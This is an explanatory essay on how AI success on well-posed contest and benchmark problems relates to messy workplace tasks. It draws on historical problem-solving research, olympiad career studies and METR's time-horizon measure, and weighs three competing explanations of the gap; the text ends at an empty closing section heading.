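# Well-posed contest problems and messy real work: what AI success on one says about the other

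## How contest problems differ from real tasks

A well-posed problem gives the solver all the necessary information and has an answer that a fixed rule can check. Mathematics olympiads, programming contests and most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) consist of such problems. Paid work is usually different. A manager who asks for a report may leave out facts it depends on, may not yet have decided what it is for, and may judge it by unwritten standards. Researchers have studied this contrast since the 1950s, calling the two kinds of problem well-defined and ill-defined, well-structured and ill-structured, or academic and practical. *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a teaching guide from SERC at Carleton College, gives "messy" as another word for ill-structured.

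Messiness here means the features of a task, other than its length and technical difficulty, that make it less well posed: missing information, unclear goals, unwritten standards, irreversible mistakes, changing conditions, and dependence on other people.

The contrast matters for AI because researchers test AI agents (AI models that run in a loop with tools so they can act over many steps) mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities that benchmarks can measure and the abilities people care about. Whether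 he is right depends partly on how the two kinds of task differ.

### What a contest guarantees

The clearest case is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the stages in choosing the US olympiad team, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A very easy question in that style would ask how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. Anyone who understands the words has all the facts needed to solve it. Asking the examiner what she meant would not change the answer, and every grader, human or machine, would mark a given answer the same way.

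Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students, write proofs. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) describes the format as six problems from geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, each worth seven points. Mathematicians mark the proofs, which takes more judgment than checking whether two integers match, but the marking rule is still fixed in advance. They check whether the argument proves the statement, not whether anybody has a use for it.

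A programming contest falls between these. The problem statement describes the input, the output and the limits on running time and memory. The judge then runs each program on test inputs that the contestant never sees. The statement gives all the requirements, so a program that meets them on every allowed input will pass these hidden tests. At work, the requirements themselves can be hidden. An employee may learn that the company never shows clients a certain number only when a draft is sent back for including it.

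Contestants also know that a short solution exists, even though the problem statement doesn't say so. Agarwal and Gaule point out that olympiad problems, unlike research problems, are known to have a solution, and that contestants must find it quickly, with no access to the literature and no help from other mathematicians. A contestant who is stuck after an hour can therefore be sure that the fault lies in her approach. A researcher can't infer that, and neither can an analyst whose figures don't add up, because the figures themselves may be wrong. The contestant's problem also doesn't change while she works on it.

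### Definitions since the 1950s

The oldest definition of a well-defined problem in AI requires only a way to check answers. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on a wrong solution. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such test, so McCarthy could restate every well-defined problem as finding an input n for which f_m(n) = r, given a machine m and a wanted output r, where f_m is the function that machine m computes.

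One procedure always finds n if it exists. It runs the test on each integer for a few steps before running any for longer, so that a computation that never ends doesn't block the rest. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. His method worked backwards from the test alone and used no facts about the world. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that even at the time the idea "didn't seem promising". The 1956 paper also acknowledges that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined in his sense, because their answers are more or less satisfactory and there is no way to decide in reasonable time whether the answer in hand could be better. Most reports, plans and designs are problems of this sort.

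McCarthy had used the same idea a year earlier in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Minsky (1961) adopted it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that all well-defined problems are "in one sense" trivial, because trying every possibility will eventually find a solution if one exists. In practice, such a search is hopeless. Minsky estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices.

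He also considered a weaker kind of check, a comparator, which can pick the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone doesn't make a problem well-defined, because it sets no goal. But if its preferences are consistent, a machine can use it to make progress and to do the best it can within a time limit. Much office work allows about this much checking. A manager can usually tell which of two drafts she prefers long before she could write down what would make a draft good enough.

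A contest problem comes with a way to check answers and enough information to find the right one. "Guess the number on the card in my pocket" is well-defined by McCarthy's standard, since turning the card over checks any guess, but nothing in the statement helps anyone find the number. In 1985, the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg described academic problems as ones that somebody else has formulated, that include the necessary information and that have a single right answer. Practical problems, on their account, must first be formulated, lack some of the necessary information and allow several acceptable answers, each with its own drawbacks.

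The psychologist Walter Reitman studied problems that begin with almost no specification. His essay *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (1964) and a book published the next year were the first extensive treatment of the subject. His best-known case is a composer who talked aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up one theme in turn. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts that Reitman wanted to show psychologists that computer programs could model such thinking. The composer starts with one requirement, that the piece be a fugue, and even this is incompletely specified, which Reitman called an open constraint. The composer supplies every further requirement, as each decision leads to the next.

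### Simon's doubts about the boundary

Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and AI, thought this picture applied far beyond music. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. (1) There is a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Some representation (a "problem space") can hold (2) the starting state, the goal and everything in between, (3) the possible moves, and (4) any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem. (5) If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy. (6) All this takes only a feasible amount of computation and search.

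Simon then shows that few problems are fully well structured. A mechanical procedure can check a proof in formal logic, but a good prover may reason about the system from outside it or borrow an analogy from another proof, and that knowledge isn't part of the original problem space. Chess is even less well structured. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so players use an approximate evaluation instead. When the opponent then does something unexpected, the player can't take back the earlier move and faces a new problem. Simon therefore calls chess well structured within a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

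Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it. No list could cover all the materials and forms the architect might consider, and there is not yet a criterion for a good result. Simon argues that the architect never faces the whole problem at once. Thinking about the heating brings to mind a target temperature, the coldest weather to expect and the heat loss through the walls, and for the next hour the architect has a well-structured problem. The architect keeps remembering new requirements and works on one small problem at a time. This method can fail if solutions to the parts conflict or a requirement never comes to mind.

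Organisations work in much the same way. Simon quotes a British naval official's account of how the Admiralty designed a battleship. Senior officers set the speed and armour in general terms, about fourteen departments each worked out their own part, and conflicts were settled at round-table conferences. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, even though the problem of designing the whole ship met none of the six criteria.

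Simon concludes from this that there is no real boundary between well-structured problems (WSPs) and ill-structured problems (ISPs). He writes, admitting to a little exaggeration, that "there are no WSPs, only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers". He also saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process to handle ill-structured problems. His argument for a continuum is convincing, but his conclusion about AI is less secure because it depends so much on recalling the right requirement at the right moment. An experienced architect can do this with a good memory, handbooks and specialists to call. Simon himself grants that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured.

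### One office request, rewritten

Even an ordinary request can leave a lot to work out. Suppose a manager writes to an analyst, "Prepare the sales forecast for Thursday." The analyst can't even tell from this whether Thursday is the deadline, the date of a meeting or the day whose sales the manager wants to know, though most colleagues would accept the request without question.

A more careful manager might write: "By 9 a.m. on Thursday, send me a forecast of invoiced revenue in the northern region for January to March 2026, month by month." That helps a good deal, and a competent analyst could start. But the analyst still has to choose data and a method, and still doesn't know what the manager will do with the result. To turn the request into a contest problem, someone has to go much further:

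"The attached file gives invoiced revenue in the northern region, in euros, for every month of 2024 and 2025. Divide the 2025 total by the 2024 total. Multiply the revenue of January, February and March 2025 by this ratio. Give the sum, to the nearest thousand."

If the totals are 6.0 million and 6.3 million euros, the ratio is 1.05. If the three months brought in 400,000, 420,000 and 500,000 euros, multiplying each by the ratio gives forecasts of 420,000, 441,000 and 525,000 euros. The answer is their sum, 1,386,000 euros, which a program can mark.

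| Left open by the original request | Settled by the final version | Work that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, invoices or cash received; which region and currency | Invoices, northern region, euros | Knowing which figure the company's directors are used to seeing |
| Which months | January to March 2026 | Finding out which decision the forecast will inform |
| Which records to trust | One attached file | Locating the records, and noticing that sales and finance disagree |
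| How to forecast | A formula | Judging whether last year is any guide to this one |
| What a good forecast is | One number, correct to the nearest thousand | Knowing whether the reader would rather have a cautious figure or a hopeful one |
| Whom to ask | Nobody | Deciding which colleague is worth interrupting |

Suppose a customer who accounts for a fifth of the region's revenue gave notice in December, and only one salesperson knows. An analyst who talks to her will cut the forecast from 1,386,000 euros to about 1,109,000. The marking program will mark the lower figure wrong and the higher one right, but the manager would want the lower one if she knew about the notice.

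The rewrite could take another course. It could leave the method open and score each forecast, at the end of March, against the revenue that actually came in. Then the check is fixed and fair, and it rewards the analyst who heard about the customer. The statement is still incomplete, though, since the news about the customer is nowhere in it. So a task can be easy to score and still be messy in the sense of missing information. (The manager, who needs a number on Thursday, can't wait until April to find out whose was best.)

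The right-hand column includes judgement and access to information as well as skill. Doubting that last year is a guide takes judgement. Access matters because an analyst who has never met the salesperson will miss the news, however clever she is. We can't tell which of these someone lacked from their failure on the original request alone.

### Whether people who are good at one are good at the other

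If solving the rewritten version and handling the original required the same abilities, a contest score would be a good guide to both. Psychologists have tested this on people, with mixed results.

Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995), in *Cognitive processes in well‐defined and ill‐defined problem solving*, gave people well-defined problems, which had a single guaranteed solution, and ill-defined problems, which had several possible solutions, none guaranteed. As they predicted, performance on one kind was independent of performance on the other. People's beliefs about the nature of knowledge, such as how certain it is, were related to their performance on the ill-defined problems only. They concluded that people use separate mental processes to solve the two kinds.

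A missing correlation is weak support for such a strong conclusion. Graders tend to agree less about open-ended answers than about answers with a key, and unreliable grades shrink correlations. If two skills truly correlate at 0.5, but the test of one has a reliability of 0.8 and the test of the other only 0.4, the scores will correlate at 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.28. In a small sample, a correlation that low could easily be mistaken for no correlation.

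Other studies found overlap between the two kinds of problem. Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003) found that knowledge of the subject and skill in justifying an answer predicted students' scores on both well-structured and ill-structured science problems. Attitudes to science, and the habit of planning and monitoring one's own thinking, predicted only the ill-structured scores. Lodewyk and colleagues (2009) gave students one task of each kind. Grades were higher on the well-structured task, and academically weaker students struggled particularly with the ill-structured one, with lower grades, less interest and less confidence that they could manage it. This suggests that performance on the two kinds of task is not fully independent, since general achievement at school seems to have carried over.

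*Ill-Structured Problems as Multiple-Choice Items*, a study from the testing organisation ETS, found no sign that its ill-structured questions measured a different ability from ordinary logical-reasoning questions. The ill-structured questions required examinees to go beyond the information given and supply some assumptions themselves. But because the questions were multiple-choice, someone had already listed the possible answers and fixed the right one, which restored much of the structure the questions were supposed to lack. The null result may therefore reflect the answer format more than the examinees' abilities. Taken together, the studies make it most likely that the abilities people use on well-structured and ill-structured problems partly overlap, with planning and self-monitoring mattering more on ill-structured ones.

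The evidence on contests and careers is larger and more favourable to contests. Agarwal and Gaule followed 4,710 people who competed in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. About 22% of them earned a doctorate in mathematics. Higher scorers were more likely to earn one, published more mathematics and were cited more often. Scores on the hardest problems were especially informative about later success. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments.

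Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, widened the comparison to five science olympiads and 126 scientific awards. Former olympiad participants had won 107 of the 2,124 prizes, about 5%. One IMO gold medallist in 56 had won a major prize, against one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university on this measure. In a later version of the paper, medallists won 10% of the most prestigious prizes, twenty times the rate of graduates from top universities.

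Research mathematics is much less well posed than an olympiad paper, so these figures are evidence that success on one can predict success on the other. But the evidence is narrow, mostly covering the move from contest mathematics to research mathematics. IMO participants won about an eighth of the mathematics prizes in the 2024 data, but only 11 prizes in all other fields combined. The chemistry olympiad had produced one winner and the biology olympiad none. The studies count prizes, publications and doctorates, and do not record whether former contestants were better than their colleagues at everyday work, such as preparing a forecast by a deadline.

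IMO scores don't fully determine later research output. Among participants with equal scores, those from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries, and received 56% fewer citations. Talented teenagers needed teachers, money and colleagues to become productive researchers. A medal predicts a career partly because the medallist then spends ten years learning to do research, and partly because people who enjoy olympiad problems tend to have other traits that are useful in research. An AI system that does well on the same problems need not have those traits, so we can't assume that the human correlation applies to AI.

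### Messiness, difficulty and length

People call a task "hard" when it is difficult, long or messy, but a task can have any one of these properties without the others. A task is difficult if few people have the knowledge or ingenuity to do it. It is long if it takes a skilled person many hours. It is messy if its statement is incomplete, its standard of success is unclear or its surroundings are unstable.

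The last problem on an olympiad paper is very difficult, but it takes at most a few hours and is not messy. The famous open problems of mathematics, several of which AI has now solved, are even more difficult and just as exactly stated. Adding up ten thousand receipts by hand takes a long time but is neither difficult nor messy. Deciding whether an email to an unhappy client is too blunt takes a minute and no special training, but it is messy because the right answer depends on the client, last month's phone call and what the firm wants from the relationship.

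The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It counts a task as long only if the task is hard to divide this way. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

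In real work these properties tend to occur together. A three-month project gives the client more time to change her mind than an hour-long one, and it involves more people. Simon remarked that each move in chess may be well structured while the game is not, and the same applies to long projects. Lee similarly says that such complications will matter more as AI agents take on tasks lasting weeks or months. If agents fail at long, messy tasks, comparing these with short, clean ones does not by itself show whether the length or the mess caused the failure.

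### The time horizon

METR's measure accounts for task length explicitly and is the basis of the best-known forecasts of AI capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about thirty hours. They timed most of the tasks by paying skilled people who were new to the project, whom they call baseliners, to do them. They then gave AI agents the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored the results.

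The time horizon of an agent is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues find it by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the time the task takes a person (the geometric mean over the baseliners who succeeded). The fit gives h, the agent's time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

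Kwa and colleagues found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They also report that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter for o3, the model would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86. The curve then predicts that o3 succeeds on 63% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 34% at four-hour tasks and 22% at eight-hour tasks.

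These percentages are averages over many tasks and are a poor guide to any single one. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore differed greatly in how hard they were for the model, and the difference must come from some factor that the formula doesn't include. Messiness is one candidate, which is why Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on sixteen messiness factors.

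The forecasts come from the trend in the horizon, h, which doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. Going from 110 minutes to a working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours, takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at that pace. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, they forecast that models will reach a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress since early 2025 has been faster than the long-run trend. Lee reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. By May 2026 METR had warned on its page that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

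METR also says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It designed them to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check, partly so that agents and the people they are compared with would compete on equal terms. An eight-hour horizon, by its account, means that an agent can do about half of what a newly hired contractor could do in a day on tasks of this type. Such an agent may still be unable to take over a day's work from an employee who knows the project, the customers and their colleagues.

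## Three views of why AI does better on contest problems

Critics and defenders of METR's chart mostly agree that an AI agent can do less in a workplace than its time horizon suggests. They disagree about why, which matters for forecasts based on test scores. On the separate-difficulty view, messy work requires abilities that clean tests don't measure, so we can learn little about such work from rising scores. On the same-trend view, messiness lowers performance at any given date, but AI improves on messy tasks as fast as on clean ones. On the missing-context view, the AI lacks facts and feedback that a colleague would have, and a person without them would do badly too.

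All three views could be partly true. An agent may lack facts and also have poor judgement, and either fault may shrink quickly or slowly. But each view on its own leads to some predictions that the others don't.

### What a program can grade

The separate-difficulty view begins with how researchers choose test tasks. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, few have heavy penalties for a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. Automatic scoring matters most to this argument. A program can only mark answers in a form it can handle, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments".

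Other filters have the same effect. METR had at least one person complete each task from the instructions provided, to confirm that it was possible. This is sensible quality control, but it excludes any task that nobody could finish without consulting a colleague. METR also limited the consequences of mistakes, partly to save money on human attempts. Test makers also filter tasks drawn from real work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems reported in large open-source software projects, includes only those that are well specified and that a program can check.

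This kind of selection can mislead us about progress as well as present ability. Suppose a program can grade a quarter of the tasks in some job, and an agent succeeds at 80% of those tasks and 30% of the others. Its test score is 80%, but its success rate across the job is 42.5%. If the next model succeeds at 95% and 35%, the test score rises by 15 points, but the success rate across the job rises by only 7.5 points.

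Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, treats METR's own list of differences as a reason to distrust its chart. In his view, METR measures whether AI can sometimes complete "contrived software engineering tasks whose 'lengths' are spuriously determined". He thinks the headline result should have been performance on the messiest half of METR's tasks, where by his reading no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He also objects that some answers are public. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's 170 tasks, have published solutions. Models may have seen these in training, which they could not have done for a problem that has just come up at work.

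Ramez Naam makes the selection argument more generally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), without accusing anyone of carelessness. He argues that if a test must mechanically score each attempt as a success or failure, its makers will end up favouring clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

Perhaps the best argument for this view comes from Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, although he stands by the trend himself. In a January 2026 note on METR's website, he points out that anything a program can grade can also be used for training. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the successful ones more likely. Kwa writes that to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would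 essentially have to make more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

If selection were the only cause, tests would just happen to measure the abilities where AI looks best. Training on gradable tasks would also make the abilities themselves more uneven, because companies can improve a model most easily on tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI system could then become excellent at olympiad problems and remain mediocre at deciding which problem is worth solving.

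METR has begun to test this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest evaluations. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

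These results fit the separate-difficulty view, but they fit the same-trend view almost as well. If judgement improves at the same pace as coding from a lower starting point, we should also expect poor evaluations today and good ones later. METR would need to run the same tasks on several generations of models to tell the two views apart.

Defenders of the tests can reply that the selection of tasks also works against AI. Kwa and colleagues note that benchmark makers often pick tasks because current models fail at them. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. A suite chosen this way could understate what AI can do on ordinary work of the same length, and nobody has shown whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

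Skills that models learn from gradable tasks may also carry over to other work. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Changing course after a mistake is at least as useful in an office as in a contest. But half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. That would be a worse habit in an office, where there may be no grader to catch the mistake.

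If the separate-difficulty view is right, agents should do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, even when they have all the relevant facts. The gap should also widen, or at least not close, as companies train on a growing number of gradable tasks.

### A constant handicap

People who forecast from METR's trend can accept that AI does worse on messy tasks and still think the forecast is roughly right. Kwa and colleagues predict that even if "the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10", in under a decade agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Kwa later wrote that the important numbers were the long-run growth rate and the date it implies for month-long tasks, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model".

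The reason is that time horizons grow exponentially. If an agent has a horizon h, and horizons double every D days, the time until they reach a longer task length M is

T = D × log₂(M/h)

Kwa and colleagues work through an example using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and an earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every 218 days. A month of work is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is about 257 times o1's horizon. Reaching a one-month horizon therefore takes about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256), or about 4.8 years.

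If o1's horizon on real work was only half as long, one more doubling makes up the difference. That adds 218 days, or 0.6 years, and moves the forecast from the second half of 2029 to 2030. If the horizon was right but the doubling time is really 436 days, each of the eight doublings takes twice as long, which adds 4.8 years and moves the forecast to 2034. The forecasts start from December 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

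Whatever the starting horizon or target, a handicap that divides the horizon by k adds D × log₂(k) to the forecast, where D is the doubling time. A tenfold handicap adds 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at seven months per doubling. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's chart at four months, which would reduce the delay to about 13 months.

| Factor by which messiness shortens the horizon | Delay if horizons double every seven months | Delay if they double every four months |
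|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months |

The handicap from messiness can also be expressed as a time lag. If messiness divides the horizon by ten and the doubling time is four months, agents' horizon on messy work today equals their horizon on clean tests about 13 months ago. Faster progress shortens the lag, so the same handicap matters less for forecasts.

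Forecasters have often relied on this reasoning. *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, extended the trend and projected that AI would reach month-long tasks in 2028. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes using the trend to predict the best horizon at the end of 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She guessed 24 because growth might have sped up recently, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her forecast soon looked too low, because METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous version. She doesn't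 take the 12 hours literally, but her experience fits the calculation above, in that the risky assumption was the pace of growth.

Some evidence suggests that horizons can differ greatly while growing at similar rates. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method to other fields, it found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR describes the growth in these other fields as similarly exponential. At seven months per doubling, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter amounts to a lag of three to four years. This shows that a large gap can stay roughly constant, but these fields differ more in subject than in messiness, so it doesn't show whether the gap caused by messiness stays constant too.

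Witkin objects that this argument works only if the errors are the same size for every task, and he thinks they vary with task length. METR's baseliners were unfamiliar with the code they worked on, and on METR's own software issues, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. He argues that experts couldn't do a very short task much faster, but they might do a long one much faster. If so, METR has overstated the length of long tasks more than short ones, and AI is improving more slowly than the chart suggests.

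METR's horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the 110-minute tasks tenfold but got the 2-second tasks right, the true growth over the same period would be a factor of 330, or 8.4 doublings. The doubling time would then be about 290 days instead of 207. Kwa says, less exactly, that errors related to task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths.

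But a modest change in the doubling time can change a forecast a lot. Starting from o3, the original figures put month-long tasks 3.7 years away. With a horizon of 11 minutes and a doubling time of 290 days, they are 7.8 years away. A constant tenfold handicap would account for 1.9 of the 4.1 extra years, and the slower growth for the other 2.2. Witkin is therefore right that uneven errors matter more than even ones, although an error this large would still leave a fast exponential trend.

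A reanalysis of METR's data supports Kwa on the pace of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it did, their quick work would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the measured growth too slow, the opposite of the error Witkin suspects.

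The trend comes from clean tasks, and correcting the human times doesn't change that. Kwa and colleagues report that performance rose about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the cleaner half, which is the main direct evidence for the same-trend view. But even their messier tasks are fairly clean, and they say they can't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks in a software engineer's job.

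Naam thinks newer data shows such a slowdown. He looks at the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and compares what METR's trend implies with records that OpenAI and Google have published of their employees' use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the trend implied 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. A factor of 133 is 7.1 doublings. If the gap stayed constant, OpenAI's figure would lag the trend by about four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months. Naam says the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend.

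If that holds up, it would be strong evidence against the same-trend view, but four months is a short period. Naam also estimated the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores, and the figure is beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The internal tasks may have changed too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers give agents increasingly complex tasks. If people hand over harder work whenever agents improve, success at a given task length can stay flat while the agents get better.

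The company records are more useful as evidence that length explains less in real work than in tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Together with the 12-minute figure, this implies that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is roughly ten times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time, compared with four to six times on METR's tests. Agents at OpenAI thus fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones. The kind of work clearly matters, since they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Code is usually easier to check automatically than most office work, so gradability can't be the whole explanation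 either.

### What nobody told the AI

An essay from the research group Epoch AI begins with the question of why people still write their own emails if AI can do tasks that take people an hour and most emails take less. AI systems write fluent emails faster than any human. The essay's author went through emails received over the previous year to see what had stopped an AI from handling them. To answer someone offering a job, the AI would have needed to know whether the author was interested and when the author was free. Following up on a project required knowing what the two people had said in an earlier conversation, and advising someone who wanted to work in the same field required knowing how Epoch AI operates from the inside.

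In these cases, the missing-context view is persuasive. A clever temporary worker who received the same email on her first morning, with no calendar and nobody to ask, couldn't have answered it either, and we wouldn't conclude that she lacked judgement or was bad at writing. But in one of the essay's examples, where people asked for comments on specialised work, the author thought the AI lacked the expertise. The author also grants that AI might fail at some of the other emails even with the right information.

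METR uses similar reasoning when it compares agents with human baseliners, who also lack context. If an agent fails at a task that an employee does easily, the employee's familiarity with the project may explain part of the difference. A fair comparison would be with a newcomer when measuring the agent's ability, and with the employee when measuring its usefulness.

Agents in tests also lack feedback. A new analyst who uses the wrong currency in a first draft gets a comment and corrects it, but on a typical benchmark the first submission is final. Kwa says METR has no tasks with repeated interaction with a person, and that this makes it unclear what very long horizons mean. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone who gets ordinary feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the same project with no feedback at all.

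Letting the agent try again without feedback would help only modestly. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose it succeeds half the time on those tasks, always succeeds on half of the rest, and always fails on the other half, for an overall success rate of 50%. If a reviewer spots every failure and asks for one more attempt without saying what went wrong, success rises only to about 58%, because the second attempt helps only on the mixed tasks. To do much better, the reviewer has to tell the agent something it didn't know, such as which currency the directors expect. If the missing-context view is right, such feedback should bring large gains.

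Firms can also change the work to suit the AI. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research goals, assess the results and make decisions about releasing systems. The researchers have turned part of their job into well-posed problems and given those to the AI.

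The obvious objection is that this conversion may be most of the work, which is consistent with Simon's remark about the effort of structuring problems. The Epoch AI essay itself points out that giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it what people said in a corridor would mean regularly recording conversations in person, which raises concerns about security, privacy and manners. The AI would also need to learn each user's preferences, many of which the user has never put into words. The essay adds that automating tasks has historically required firms to reorganise a lot of their work, which helps explain why automation takes time.

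Whether writing down the context saves time depends largely on how often the task comes up. Suppose a monthly report takes an employee four hours, or 48 hours a year. If she spends 20 hours writing down where the figures come from and what the readers want, and then half an hour checking each AI-written report, she spends 26 hours in the first year. If the firm needed the report only once, the same 20 hours would be a waste. The missing-context view therefore gives more reason to expect AI to help with routine work than with new projects, where people are still finding out what they want.

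Agents sometimes have access to the information they need and don't use it. In one of METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues told agents that a document in their working environment described an interface they had to use. The agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the document only after an error. They tended to do the same on other tasks, assuming they knew what to do and looking for information only after failing. Giving an agent more documents wouldn't fix this, because the weakness is in finding context. These agents used models released by early 2025, and newer models may check for information before guessing.

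People who lack context also fail somewhat differently from models. On METR's internal software issues, outsiders often had to look up the tools, while models knew the tools but seemed to struggle with the larger context of the code. If newcomers and agents lack the same information but struggle with different things, information can't be the only difference between them and insiders.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that longer horizons might eventually solve the problem. They chose a month as their target partly because new employees begin to finish training and become useful after about that long. An AI that could handle a month of work might therefore learn a firm's habits as a new employee does, without anyone having to write everything down for it. But the forecast depends on agents getting better at gathering context as they get better at long tasks. METR designed its tasks to require little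 context, so we can't use success on them to test that assumption.

To test the missing-context view, researchers would have to vary the information they provide and keep the rest of the task the same. If people and agents both do badly when a fact is missing, and both recover when they get it, that supports the view. If people recover and agents don't, the agents have some further weakness.

### Where the views disagree

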